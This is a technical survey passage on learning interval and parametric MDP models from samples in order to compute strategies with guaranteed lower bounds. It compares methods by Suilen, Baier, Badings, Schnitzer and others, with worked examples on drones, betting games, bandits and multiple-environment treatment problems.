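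## Strategies from learned interval models, 2022 and 2023

Safe policy improvement has to work with data that someone else collected. An agent that can still act in the environment collects its own data, so it has to choose how to explore as well as which strategy to return. UCRL2 uses one optimistic strategy for both. Two later methods learn an interval MDP from samples. They can explore with one strategy and return another, along with a lower bound on the returned strategy's value. Suilen and colleagues (2022) explore optimistically, while Baier and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent with few samples should stay close to what has already worked.

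Both methods assume a grey box with a known positive lower limit on the transition probabilities.

### An optimistic explorer that returns a robust strategy

The 2022 method repeats four steps.

1. It starts with a wide interval for every transition probability.
2. It computes the best strategy for the most favourable model within the intervals and follows it from the start state. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or can no longer reach it.
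3. When the agent has tried some action in some state as often since the last update as in all earlier rounds together, the method updates the intervals. UCRL2 uses the same rule to end its phases.
4. It computes a robust strategy for the updated intervals. The user can stop here and take that strategy, or let the method return to step 2.

The delivery robot with two routes shows why it makes sense to separate exploring from returning a strategy. This method would send the robot along the short route to learn more about it. If the user stopped the learning then, the method would still return the strategy that takes the long route, which has the better worst case.

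### Intervals that update linearly

Suilen and colleagues compute the intervals in two ways. PAC intervals use Hoeffding's inequality. Linearly updating intervals come from a Bayesian method that Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin published in 2009. Each transition starts with a prior interval and a prior strength, which is itself a range. A strength of [5, 10] means that the prior interval counts for at least five and at most ten earlier tries. If N new tries of an action lead to a given successor k times, both limits of that successor's interval move according to

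new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N).

Here n is the larger strength if the data agree with the prior and the smaller one if they conflict, so a prior that conflicts with the data loses influence faster. The lower limits conflict with the data if any successor's frequency is below its lower limit, and the upper limits conflict if any successor's frequency is above its upper limit. After the update, both strengths rise by N.

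Suppose an action either advances the agent or resets it, and both outcomes have a prior interval of [0.4, 0.6] with strength [5, 10]. The table gives the new interval for advancing after 20 tries.

| Advances in 20 tries | n | New lower limit | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | (10 × 0.4 + 10) / 30 = 0.47 | (10 × 0.6 + 10) / 30 = 0.53 |
| 2 | 5 | (5 × 0.4 + 2) / 25 = 0.16 | (5 × 0.6 + 2) / 25 = 0.20 |

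With two advances, the observed rate of advancing is 0.1, below 0.4, so the lower limits conflict. The rate of resetting is 0.9, above 0.6, so the upper limits conflict too.

The resulting interval, [0.16, 0.20], does not contain the observed rate of 0.1. If the agent keeps advancing in exactly a tenth of its tries, later intervals get closer to 0.1 but never contain it. After 1,000 tries, the lower limit is still 0.1015. Suilen and colleagues point out that the method corrects itself as data arrive, and that the intervals converge to the true probabilities in a fixed environment, but this does not guarantee that any particular interval contains the true probability.

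The interval after two advances is also narrower than the one after ten (0.04 against 0.07), although contradictory data should leave the agent less certain. This happens because a conflict at one successor changes n for all of them in the printed rule. If the rule compared each limit only with the frequency of its own successor, the upper limit after two advances would be (10 × 0.6 + 2)/30 = 0.27. The interval would be wider but still not contain 0.1.

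In their experiments, Suilen and colleagues used a much wider prior interval, [0.0001, 0.9999], again with strength [5, 10]. With this prior, two advances in 20 tries give [0.07, 0.40], which is similar to Hoeffding's interval of [0, 0.40] with an error probability of 0.05. With more data, the linearly updating interval becomes much narrower than Hoeffding's, as long as no conflict occurs. Its width after N tries is about 10/(10 + N), whereas Hoeffding's shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. After 1,000 tries, the linearly updating interval is 0.01 wide and Hoeffding's is 0.086 wide.

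The sampling error also shrinks as 1/√N, so the linearly updating intervals soon become too narrow. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and processes the results in one batch. The interval contains the true probability of 0.5 only if the number of heads is between 496 and 504, which happens about 22 per cent of the time.

Linearly updating intervals therefore have no PAC guarantee, and Baier and colleagues call them potentially unsafe. They can still lead to good strategies, because choosing the right action only requires ranking the options correctly. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) accepts intervals without a guarantee when computing a strategy, but uses PAC intervals to certify the strategy's performance.

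### An error in the printed PAC formula

For the PAC intervals to be correct all at once with probability at least 1 − γ, a learner has to divide γ among the transitions before computing each interval. The 2022 paper instead computes Hoeffding's half-width for the full γ and then divides that half-width by the number of transitions.

The difference is large even in a small model. The 30-state chain has three actions per state and two successors per action, so it has about 180 transitions. The table gives the half-width after 1,000 tries of an action for γ = 0.01.

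| Calculation | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Correct: √(ln(2 × 180/γ) / (2N)) | 0.072 |
| As printed: √(ln(2/γ) / (2N)) / 180 | 0.0003 |

The printed intervals are about 250 times too narrow, and they get narrower as the model gets larger. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, an interval of ±0.0003 around the observed frequency contains the true value only if exactly 500 of the 1,000 tries lead to that successor, which happens 2.5 per cent of the time.

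The experiments may well have used the correct formula, because intervals this narrow would behave almost like point estimates, and their PAC intervals did not. Baier and colleagues and Schnitzer and colleagues both give the correct version, which divides the error rate.

Suilen and colleagues also centre their intervals on an estimate that includes a prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. For an action with two successors, this prior has the same effect as observing each result nine more times. Two advances in 20 tries then give an estimate of (2 + 9)/(20 + 18) = 0.29 instead of 0.1. The inequality does not cover this shift, which becomes unimportant with more data.

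Even with both corrections, the guarantee would not hold for a learner that keeps updating its intervals until the result is good enough. Kueffner and colleagues showed in 2026 that the PAC proofs in the 2022 and 2023 papers fail because the methods use the whole error allowance again at every update.

### Results on a chain and a betting game

Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning the model: linearly updating intervals, PAC intervals, point estimates and a modified UCRL2. They ran each experiment 100 times, using six small environments that included the chain, a 10 × 10 grid world and a bandit task, in which the agent chooses among 99 actions with different success rates. After every update they measured how well the current strategy did in the true environment and compared this with the value the learner had predicted.

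Linearly updating intervals produced an optimal strategy first in all six environments. PAC intervals were about as fast on the chain and the grid world. On the chain, both methods chose wrong actions after about five runs but found the optimal strategy after about 100. The modified UCRL2 chose wrong actions there after about 1,000 runs and found the optimal strategy only after more than 100,000.

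Much of this gap comes from the width of UCRL2's intervals. On the chain, with an allowed error of 0.01 and after 100,000 steps, an action must be tried about 7,500 times before the radius of UCRL2's L1 ball falls below 1. A Hoeffding interval with the error correctly divided among 180 transitions has a half-width below 1 after six tries. The modified version also used the radius of the ball as the half-width of each probability's interval. With two successors, a ball of radius d allows each probability to change by only d/2, so the modification made the intervals twice as wide as necessary.

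UCRL2 is designed to bound the reward lost while learning, and its constants are chosen for a worst-case proof. In this test it had to produce a good robust strategy quickly, and the reward it earned while learning did not count. The result shows that UCRL2's confidence regions are a poor basis for robust planning with little data, but it provides little evidence about UCRL2 as a learning algorithm.

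In the Betting Game, the agent starts with ten coins and makes six bets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 coins. It gains the amount of the bet if it wins and loses that amount otherwise. In the unfavourable version, the agent wins with probability 0.2, so it should never bet. The three interval methods avoided betting from the start. With a wide interval, the worst case is that nearly every bet loses, so a robust agent keeps its coins until the data justify betting.

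The learner with point estimates did worse and needed almost 10,000 runs to recover. Its prior probability of winning was 0.5, at which betting breaks even on average. A single early win raises the estimate to 10/19, or about 0.53, which makes the bet look profitable. The learner estimates the probability separately for each bet in each situation, so some of its hundreds of estimates are likely to be too high by chance.

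The unfavourable game is an easy test for robust methods because their initial caution is already optimal. The favourable version, with a winning probability of 0.8, is a better test because the agent has to learn that betting is worthwhile. The method using linearly updating intervals was the first to find the optimal strategy in this version too.

Point estimates were also especially likely to predict more reward than the strategy earned, as with the delivery robot's short route. The interval methods usually predicted less than the strategy earned, as a lower bound should, with some exceptions in the full results. Linearly updating intervals had the smallest prediction errors of the four methods, so their predictions were fairly reliable in these tests, even though the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities.

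### When the probabilities change

The more data a learner has averaged, the more slowly it adapts when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the prior strength. With a cap of 100, the old interval counts for at most 100 tries, however much data went into it. After 100 new tries with five successes, an interval limit of 0.95 falls to (100 × 0.95 + 5)/200 = 0.5. After another 100 tries with five successes, it falls to 0.275. However, the intervals no longer converge in a fixed environment, because the most recent data always have a noticeable effect.

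The agent also has to detect the change. If it explores optimistically and has settled on the best action, it may never try the others again. In this test, the agent followed its optimistic strategy 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose one of the other actions at random. These random choices were particularly important on the chain.

In the chain test with swapped probabilities, the swap came after 100 to 100,000 runs. Only the linearly updating intervals led to an optimal strategy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower limit on the strength. Suilen and colleagues put a similar limit on the priors of the point estimates and UCRL2, so the limit alone does not explain the intervals' advantage.

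These results are for one abrupt change in a small model. Unlike the version of UCRL2 that restarts at fixed times, the method has no bound on how much reward the agent loses after a change. Kueffner and colleagues still listed changing probabilities as future work in 2026.

### Sampling by the lower bound

Baier and colleagues consider an agent that can make only a limited number of runs. They start from the observation that people tend to rely on familiar strategies when time is short, even if a better one might exist. Optimistic exploration instead uses many samples on actions the agent knows little about.

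Their algorithm works in episodes, each with a fixed number of runs.

1. Every transition starts with the interval [p_min, 1], where p_min is the known lower limit on the probabilities.
2. In each run, the agent first tries any action it has not yet tried in the current state. Otherwise it follows the sampling strategy. A run ends at the goal or after as many steps as the model has states, so that the agent cannot collect most of its samples in one loop.
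3. After the episode, the algorithm computes Hoeffding intervals from all the data. It divides the allowed error equally among the transitions of all actions with more than one successor.
4. It runs interval value iteration to get a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action, and uses them to choose the next sampling strategy. The number of iterations grows with each episode.
5. After the last episode, it returns the strategy with the best lower bound and the one with the best upper bound.

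The usual choice in step 4 is to sample the action with the highest upper bound. Baier and colleagues instead propose sampling the action with the highest lower bound, but choosing a random action with probability ε (0.1 in their experiments). The delivery robot would then mostly use the long route and occasionally try the short one.

Under this rule, an action that has worked gets more samples, which narrows its interval and raises its lower bound, so the agent chooses it even more often. If bad luck takes the agent to an unfamiliar state, it prefers actions that lead back to familiar states, because those actions have higher lower bounds.

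Baier and colleagues prove that the bounds still converge to the optimal value, because the random actions eventually take the agent to every state. But the proof gives no useful guarantee for a limited number of runs. It relies on the agent reaching any given state within S steps with probability at least (p_min ε/A)^S, for S states and A actions. For a model with 158 states and nine actions, this minimum probability is below 10^−308.

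### Removing actions for good

The other proposal, action scoping, permanently removes unpromising actions from the model. The remaining actions then get more samples, and some states may become unreachable, which makes the model smaller.

After each episode, the algorithm computes a separate set of intervals with an error probability of h per transition. In each state, it uses the highest lower bound on any action's value as a threshold. Conservative scoping removes an action if its upper bound is below this threshold, while eager scoping removes an action if its estimated value, computed from the observed frequencies, is below it. A larger h gives narrower intervals, so scoping removes more actions.

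Suppose one action has succeeded in 70 of 100 tries and another in 45 of 100. With h = 0.05, both intervals have a half-width of 0.136.

| Action | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.564 | 0.70 | 0.836 |
| B | 0.314 | 0.45 | 0.586 |

Eager scoping removes B because 0.45 is below 0.564, while conservative scoping keeps it because 0.586 is above 0.564. If the success rates stayed the same, conservative scoping would remove B after about 120 tries of each action.

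Removal is permanent, so the agent can never restore an action it removed by mistake. An action with a true success rate of 0.75 has about a 1.6 per cent chance of failing at least four times in its first five tries. Its estimate is then at most 0.2, and eager scoping removes it if any other action has a lower bound above that. With scoping, the agent is therefore no longer guaranteed to approach the optimal strategy.

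With some actions removed, the lower bound still applies to the returned strategy, since the agent can use that strategy in the full environment. But the upper bound covers only the remaining actions, so a removed action could have a value above it.

### Racing and gambling with few samples

In RaceTrack, the agent steers a vehicle across a grid. Each move repeats the previous one, changed by at most one tile in each direction, and random disturbances can shift the vehicle. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if the vehicle hits a wall. Baier and colleagues ran 50 episodes of 940 runs on a small track and a big one, and averaged the results over ten learned strategies.

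In their main bandit test, the agent has 100 actions with success rates spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. It gets 50 episodes of 101 runs each, or about 50 tries per action. They averaged the results over 100 learned strategies.

The table gives the bounds on the value of the returned strategy with the best lower bound. The scoping results are for h = 0.05. The favourable version of the Betting Game has 235 states.

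| Model | States | Optimal value | Highest upper bound | Highest lower bound | Highest upper bound, eager scoping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaceTrack, small | 158 | 0.49 | [0.29, 0.75] | [0.33, 0.53] | [0.31, 0.69] |
| RaceTrack, big | 12,913 | 0.89 | [0.28, 0.98] | [0.41, 0.87] | [0.51, 0.97] |
| Bandit | 3 | 0.75 | [0.63, 0.92] | [0.61, 0.67] | [0.71, 0.78] |
| Betting Game, favourable | 235 | 17.55 | [13.17, 20.97] | [11.46, 12.54] | [13.18, 21.26] |

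On the small track, sampling by the lower bound gives a slightly better guarantee and a much narrower interval. The track is symmetric, so every path along one side has an equally good counterpart along the other. Sampling by the upper bound explores both and needs at least twice as many runs to reach the same confidence about one of them.

However, the narrow interval applies only to the agent's own strategy. After sampling by the lower bound, the upper bound on what any strategy could achieve is still 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the usual method, so it remains unclear how much better another strategy might be.

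Sampling by the lower bound does badly when the agent can choose actions with a certain result. Such an action needs no interval, so its lower bound is high from the start. In the favourable Betting Game, not betting always preserves the agent's coins, while a bet needs many samples before its lower bound is profitable. The agent's strategy is worth at most 12.54 coins, below both the 13.17 that the usual sampling method guarantees and the optimum of 17.55. Removing actions does not help, as the upper bound is only 13.03 even with eager scoping.

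Sampling by the lower bound also does poorly on the bandit, even though the bandit has no safe action. On average, the agent settles on an action worth at most 0.67, although the best is worth 0.75. An action that does well early gets most of the samples, and the random choices are too few to show that another is better.

Baier and colleagues tested sampling by the lower bound on 13 models. Without scoping, its guarantee for a single strategy was higher than the usual method's in five models, lower in seven and equal in one. With eager scoping in both methods, it was higher in two, lower in eight and equal in three. These full results do not support their conclusion that sampling by the lower bound generally gives equal or better guarantees, though in most models it does give a narrower interval for the strategy it returns.

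The evidence for scoping is stronger. When the agent sampled by the upper bound, eager scoping raised the guarantee in 11 of the 13 models and lowered it in none. On the big track, conservative scoping did even better than eager scoping and raised the guarantee from 0.28 to 0.61.

Part of this benefit may come from the algorithm's design. The sampling strategy changes only after each episode, so in the bandit an optimistic agent can use all 101 runs of an episode on one poor action because it has tried that action too rarely to rule it out. Scoping prevents many of these wasted episodes. An agent that updated its strategy after every run would waste fewer samples even without scoping, so scoping might help it less.

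Baier and colleagues measured the loss from scoping by computing the value of the best strategy still available after the removals. In the bandit, conservative scoping never removed the best action, but eager scoping sometimes did. With eager scoping, the average value of the best remaining action was between 0.739 and 0.75, depending on the settings.

This loss is small partly because the bandit's 100 success rates are evenly spaced, so the second-best action is only 0.005 worse than the best. In a maze where a single door leads to the goal, removing the action that opens that door would reduce the agent's value to zero. The bandit results therefore show that eager scoping rarely loses much when many actions are nearly as good as the best, but they do not show that it is safe in general.

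### Small models and few competitors

The two papers tested their methods mainly on models small enough to solve exactly, because the experiments required the optimal values. The Betting Game in the 2022 experiments has 300 states and the grid world has 100. The largest model in either paper is the big RaceTrack, with 12,913 states and 568,334 transitions.

Even at this size, solving the interval model again after every episode takes time. On a laptop, the 50 episodes took 31 minutes on the big track without scoping and 55 minutes with it, because scoping requires a second value iteration with the intervals for h. Scoping saved time only where it made many states unreachable, as in a model of a wireless network, where it reduced the time from 134 to 22 seconds.

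*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) has the same difficulty. It uses smaller models for its online learning experiments than for those that solve each model only once, because an online learner has to rebuild and solve its model repeatedly.

The choice of algorithms compared also limits the conclusions. Baier and colleagues compared only variants of their own algorithm, with optimistic sampling as the baseline. Suilen and colleagues included one established RL algorithm, UCRL2, in a form that made its intervals wider. Neither group tested Q-learning, which needs no model and so avoids solving one repeatedly, or any method that uses neural networks. The experiments support using interval models in small grey boxes where samples are expensive and the user wants a lower bound along with the strategy. They do not show how these methods compare with RL algorithms designed to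 find a good strategy from few samples.

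## Shared parameters and several possible environments, 2014 to 2026

A learner that computes a separate interval for each transition probability ignores any connection between the probabilities. In many systems, a few unknown quantities determine most of them.

Suppose a drone has to fly ten cells east and ten cells back, and the wind sometimes holds it in place. A step east succeeds with probability θ and a step west with probability 1.4 − θ, because a wind that helps in one direction hinders in the other. The operator knows only that θ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The flight takes 10/θ + 10/(1.4 − θ) steps on average, which is at most about 31.1. An interval MDP includes the range 0.5 to 0.9 for each probability but not the link between them, so its worst case has the wind against the drone in both directions and an average of 40 steps. If the flight may take at most 35 steps on average,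 the operator can guarantee this only with the model that links the two probabilities through θ.

Treating the cells separately also wastes data. Suppose the drone has made 100 tries from each cell in each direction. With a total error probability of 0.05 divided among 20 transitions, each Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.18. Pooling the ten cells in each direction leaves two probabilities to estimate, with 1,000 tries each, and reduces the half-width to 0.047.

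### Environments drawn from an unknown distribution

A parametric MDP links transition probabilities by writing them as expressions in shared parameters, such as θ and 1.4 − θ. Choosing a value for each parameter gives an ordinary MDP. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that loses messages at the same rate whether a device is probing the connection or sending useful data.

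A guarantee for all parameter values may still be impossible. For example, a drone may be able to fly in most weather, but no strategy will get it through a rare storm. Badings and colleagues therefore assume that the parameters follow a probability distribution. The distribution may be unknown, but they must be able to draw independent samples from it, for instance from weather records. They then bound the probability that a new sample gives an environment in which some strategy meets the requirement.

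Their method, the scenario approach, comes from control theory. In its simplest form, it solves N sampled environments and takes the worst of the N values as the guarantee. Suppose a share η of all environments reaches some level. The probability that all N samples reach it is η^N. Otherwise, the worst sampled value is below that level, so at least a share η of all environments does as well as the worst sample. Setting η^N equal to the allowed error 1 − β gives

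η = (1 − β)^(1/N).

With 100 samples and 99 per cent confidence, at least 95.5 per cent of environments do no worse than the worst one sampled. Raising this share to 99 per cent takes 459 samples, the same as the number of failures needed to rule out a working lever, because the calculation is the same. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters, because each sampled environment contributes only one value, but larger environments take longer to solve.

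Another version fixes the required value in advance and counts how many sampled environments miss it. If 20 out of 100 do, Badings and colleagues guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that at least 62 per cent of all environments meet the requirement. This bound is more cautious than necessary because their formula divides the allowed probability of error by the number of samples. When the required value is fixed in advance, an ordinary binomial bound doesn't need this division and gives about 69 per cent.

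They tested the method on a drone model with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, in which the drone had to reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. From 5,000 samples, they concluded with 99.99 per cent confidence that the drone can meet this requirement on at least 90.6 per cent of days if all wind directions are equally likely. If winds towards the north or the west are twice as likely as others, the figure is about 77 per cent.

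These figures allow a different strategy for each day, so they apply to an operator who can measure the weather before take-off and compute a strategy for it, but not to a drone that must use one fixed strategy.

### One strategy for environments not yet seen

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows how to compute a single strategy with a PAC guarantee for new environments, but the method requires all transition probabilities in the sampled environments. Schnitzer and colleagues removed this requirement in 2024. Their learner can only run trials in each sampled environment, so it must handle uncertainty about which environments occur and about the probabilities within each one.

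1. The learner divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. It computes a strategy from the training set, by any method.
3. In each verification environment, it collects runs and computes PAC intervals for the transition probabilities. The worst case within these intervals gives a lower bound on the strategy's value there.
4. The lowest of these bounds becomes the guaranteed value. A theorem limits the risk, which is the probability that the strategy's value in a new environment is below the guarantee.

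If the probabilities in all 300 verification environments were known exactly, the scenario formula would limit the risk to 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. But each lower bound may be wrong with probability up to 0.0001, so the probability that all 300 are right may be only 97 per cent. The theorem therefore allows for a few wrong bounds by counting their environments as failures, which raises the risk limit to 2.7 per cent.

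The table gives results for four benchmarks. The worst true value is the strategy's lowest value across the sampled environments, which the learner does not know. The observed risk is measured on 1,000 new environments. For Firewire, a network protocol, lower values are better. It had only 150 verification environments.

| Benchmark | States | Worst true value | Guaranteed value | Risk limit | Observed risk |
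|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4,096 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 303 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting Game | 480 | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Firewire | 80,980 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

With 300 verification environments, one would expect an observed risk of about 0.3 per cent, because a new environment is the worst of 301 about once in 301 times. A user who accepts more risk can raise the guaranteed value by ignoring the worst cases. Leaving out the ten lowest bounds raises the risk limit to 7.5 per cent, and the observed risk for the drone was then 5.7 per cent.

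The guarantee holds however the learner found the strategy. Schnitzer and colleagues used both robust planning on merged intervals and robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to do well in the worst of its training environments. The same check could certify a strategy trained by domain randomisation, which has no guarantee of its own. But the experiments used up to a million runs in each environment, which is only realistic in a simulator. The guarantee then holds for environments drawn from the simulator's distribution, and the real weather may follow a different one.

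### Learning the parameters

Parameter tying, an established technique, pools data from transitions with the same expression. It cannot combine data from transitions with different expressions, even if those expressions share parameters. In May 2026, the same three researchers published *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, which presents a method that can.

Their example is a Mars rover that receives messages over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message arrives is a weighted sum of the two channels' unknown reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose the learner has found intervals for two positions:

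0.70 ≤ 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ ≤ 0.74

0.78 ≤ 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ ≤ 0.82

At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the probability is 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. This is twice the first expression minus the second, so it must lie between 1.40 − 0.82 = 0.58 and 1.48 − 0.78 = 0.70. A learner that treats the positions separately would have to use the interval from 0 to 1.

In general, each interval restricts the possible parameter values, and together the intervals define a region. If all intervals are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, the region contains the true parameters. A strategy's lowest value over the region is then a lower bound on its true value.

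Because the shared parameters make this set non-rectangular, the researchers enlarge it in ways that make the problem easier to solve. The tightest version allows a different point of the region for each state and action, which requires solving a linear program for every action in every round of value iteration. A faster version uses linear programs only once, to find the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region, and then solves an ordinary interval MDP. The fastest version computes a range for each parameter separately, but its intervals can be wider than the original ones. Linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes enclose any products of parameters, such as θ₁θ₂. All these sets contain the original one, so the guarantee remains valid.

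The table compares bounds on the value of the optimal strategy after 100,000 runs, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Each computation had a limit of two hours.

| Benchmark | States | Tying alone | Range of each expression | Separate point for each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | [0.63, 0.92] | [0.75, 0.85] | [0.77, 0.84] |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | [0, 0.88] | [0.60, 0.64] | Not finished |
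| Betting Game | 93,825 | [17.5, 263] | [56.5, 65.5] | [56.5, 65.5] |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | [13, 110] | Not finished | Not finished |

For the largest rover model, using the ranges of the expressions took 2,306 seconds, compared with 2,169 for tying alone, so the much better bound took little extra time. The parallel betting model has 185,209 different expressions, too many for this method, but using the ranges of its three parameters gave the interval [25.4, 31.7] in 11 minutes. When the learner also chose where to collect data, the new method needed up to ten times fewer runs than tying to reach the same guarantee.

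All this depends on the expressions being right. If they are wrong, there may be no parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once. With correct expressions this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence that the model's structure is wrong. But if the rover had a third channel that the model left out, some values of θ₁ and θ₂ might still fit all the data, and the guarantee could fail without warning.

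### Systems with independent components

In some systems, the useful structure is independence between components. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses the example of a computer network in which each machine either works or has failed. The probability that a machine fails depends on its own state and the states of the machines connected to it. Given these states, it fails independently of the other machines.

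Ten such machines have 2^10 = 1,024 joint states. A learner that ignores the structure must estimate a distribution over up to 1,024 successors for each joint state and action. If each machine has two neighbours, a factored learner needs only eight failure probabilities per machine, or 80 for each action. Each step also provides one observation per machine.

The worst case is harder to compute, because the probability of a joint outcome is a product of uncertain probabilities. Suppose one machine fails with probability p between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability q between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits shows that both fail with probability between 0.02 and 0.18, and the other three outcomes have similar ranges. But these ranges allow combinations that no p and q can produce. For example, they allow a probability of 0.18 that both fail and 0.24 that only the second fails. The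 second machine would then fail with probability 0.42, although q is at most 0.3.

An exact method checks every combination of the corners of the machines' uncertainty sets, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so Schnitzer and colleagues use McCormick envelopes, which exclude many of the impossible combinations. In an aircraft model with 11,153 states, the exact method found a robust value of 0.73 in 42 minutes, and McCormick envelopes gave the same value in 44 seconds. A third method, multiplying the limits, took six seconds but gave only 0.65. Across seven benchmarks, multiplying the limits gave values 8 to 36 per cent worse, while McCormick envelopes showed no loss after rounding.

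The factored structure also reduced the data required. The table gives the number of runs each method needed in the aircraft model to match the guarantee that ordinary interval learning reached after a million runs. The guarantees hold with 99.99 per cent confidence.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interval learning | 1,000,000 |
| Factored, L1 sets | 300,000 |
| Factored, multiplied limits | 100,000 |
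| Factored, McCormick envelopes | 60,000 |

These savings require the components to be independent. If a power cut can stop several machines at once, the true model is not a product of separate failure probabilities, and the lower bound may be wrong no matter how much data the learner has.

### A finite list of environments

Sometimes a designer knows every environment that could occur but not which one the agent will face. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of treating a patient who belongs to one of two groups, when doctors cannot tell in advance which one. Each group has its own known transition probabilities, and the goal is a single strategy that works well for both.

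Suppose drug A cures patients of type 1 and permanently harms those of type 2, while drug B does the reverse. A harmless test is positive with probability 0.9 for type 1 and 0.1 for type 2, and the doctor can repeat it. The state records only the latest result. A memoryless strategy can give A after a positive result and B after a negative one. This cures patients of either type with probability 0.9. No memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, has a better worst case. A doctor who remembers earlier results can do better by repeating the test and following the majority of the results.

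| Approach | Guaranteed probability of a cure |
|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 0 |
| Latest test only | 0.900 |
| Majority of three tests | 0.972 |
| Majority of five tests | 0.991 |
| Majority of seven tests | 0.997 |

The interval MDP gives no useful guarantee because it allows either drug to fail, whatever the tests showed. As Raskin and Sankur note, methods that assume independence do not use the information in the agent's history, so their results tend to be too pessimistic.

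With more tests, the doctor can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1, because any finite number of tests can mislead and a doctor who tests forever never cures the patient. This gap cannot occur for reachability in an ordinary MDP, where some strategy achieves probability 1 whenever strategies can get arbitrarily close to it.

Raskin and Sankur prove that the memory needed to come within ε of 1 grows at most in proportion to ln(1/ε)/η², where η is the smallest non-zero difference between the two environments' probabilities. If the test were positive with probability 0.51 for one type and 0.49 for the other, η would fall from 0.8 to 0.02 and the limit would be 1,600 times as large. They also show that an optimal strategy can need unlimited memory, and that random choice can help, as it can under s-rectangularity.

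For two environments, Raskin and Sankur give polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a strategy can reach a goal in both with probability 1, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Deciding whether a strategy can exceed given lower probabilities is NP-hard, even if the model's only cycles are states that return to themselves. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) extends the question to more than two environments and to parity goals, which can express any LTL goal. When there can be any number of environments, deciding whether a strategy can come arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

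### Beliefs and Bayes-adaptive learning

A list of environments is a special case of a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. The hidden part of the state is which environment the agent is in, and this never changes. The agent can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each environment, and update it with Bayes' rule. If both patient types are equally likely at first, one positive test raises the probability of type 1 to 0.9 and a second raises it to 0.988.

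This structure reduces the computation needed for updates. Suilen (2020), in *Entropy Guided Decision Making in Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, points out that this computation grows linearly with the number of environments, while in a general POMDP it grows with the square of the number of states. The thesis proposes a learner that always takes the action expected to reveal the most about the environment. In a maze with three possible maps, for instance, walking into a wall can rule out one of them. Once only one map remains, the agent can solve an ordinary MDP.

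A learner that chooses actions only for the information they provide is dangerous if those actions can do lasting harm. It would give drug A at once, because the drug reveals the patient's type with certainty, and would harm every patient of type 2.

Bayes-adaptive RL accounts for both the value of information and the risk of harm. It treats the current state and the current belief as one enlarged state, and looks for the strategy with the highest average reward in the resulting MDP. An action then has value both for the reward it brings now and for the better decisions it makes possible later. The method also works when the agent starts with a probability distribution over all transition probabilities instead of a list of environments. For an action that either succeeds or fails, the belief can consist of two counts, one of successes and one of failures. If all success rates are equally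 likely at first, seven successes in ten tries give an expected success rate of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

The number of enlarged states grows quickly. One such action has 66 possible pairs of counts after up to ten tries, and six such actions have about 80 billion combinations. Exact solutions are therefore limited to very small problems.

Like domain randomisation, Bayes-adaptive RL maximises an average, so its strategy can do badly in an unlikely environment. Suppose 99 per cent of patients are of type 1 and the doctor has time for one test. Even after a negative result, the probability of type 1 is 0.917, so a Bayesian doctor gives everyone drug A and harms every patient of type 2.

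### When the state is hidden too

A robust POMDP combines partial observation with uncertain transition probabilities. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that solving these models for temporal-logic goals is equivalent to solving games in which the players have limited information. In these models, nature may choose new transition probabilities at every step, from a separate set for each state and action. The paper uses the equivalence to apply known results about such games to robust POMDPs. The table gives the results for reaching a goal state.

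| What the agent must achieve | Both see the state | Only nature sees the state | Neither sees the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on every possible run | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Success with probability 1 | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| Success with probability arbitrarily close to 1 | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| At least a given probability | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

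EXPTIME-complete problems require exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem. For problems in both NP and coNP, both yes and no answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. Latha and colleagues measure a model's size by listing every corner of its uncertainty sets. Intervals may have exponentially many corners, so a "linear time" algorithm can still take a long time on them.

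The undecidable entries rule out a general algorithm, but not one that finds good strategies with limited memory. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that searches for such strategies when the true model is one of a finite list of POMDPs. The true model stays the same throughout a run, so the agent can use its memory to work out which model it is in.

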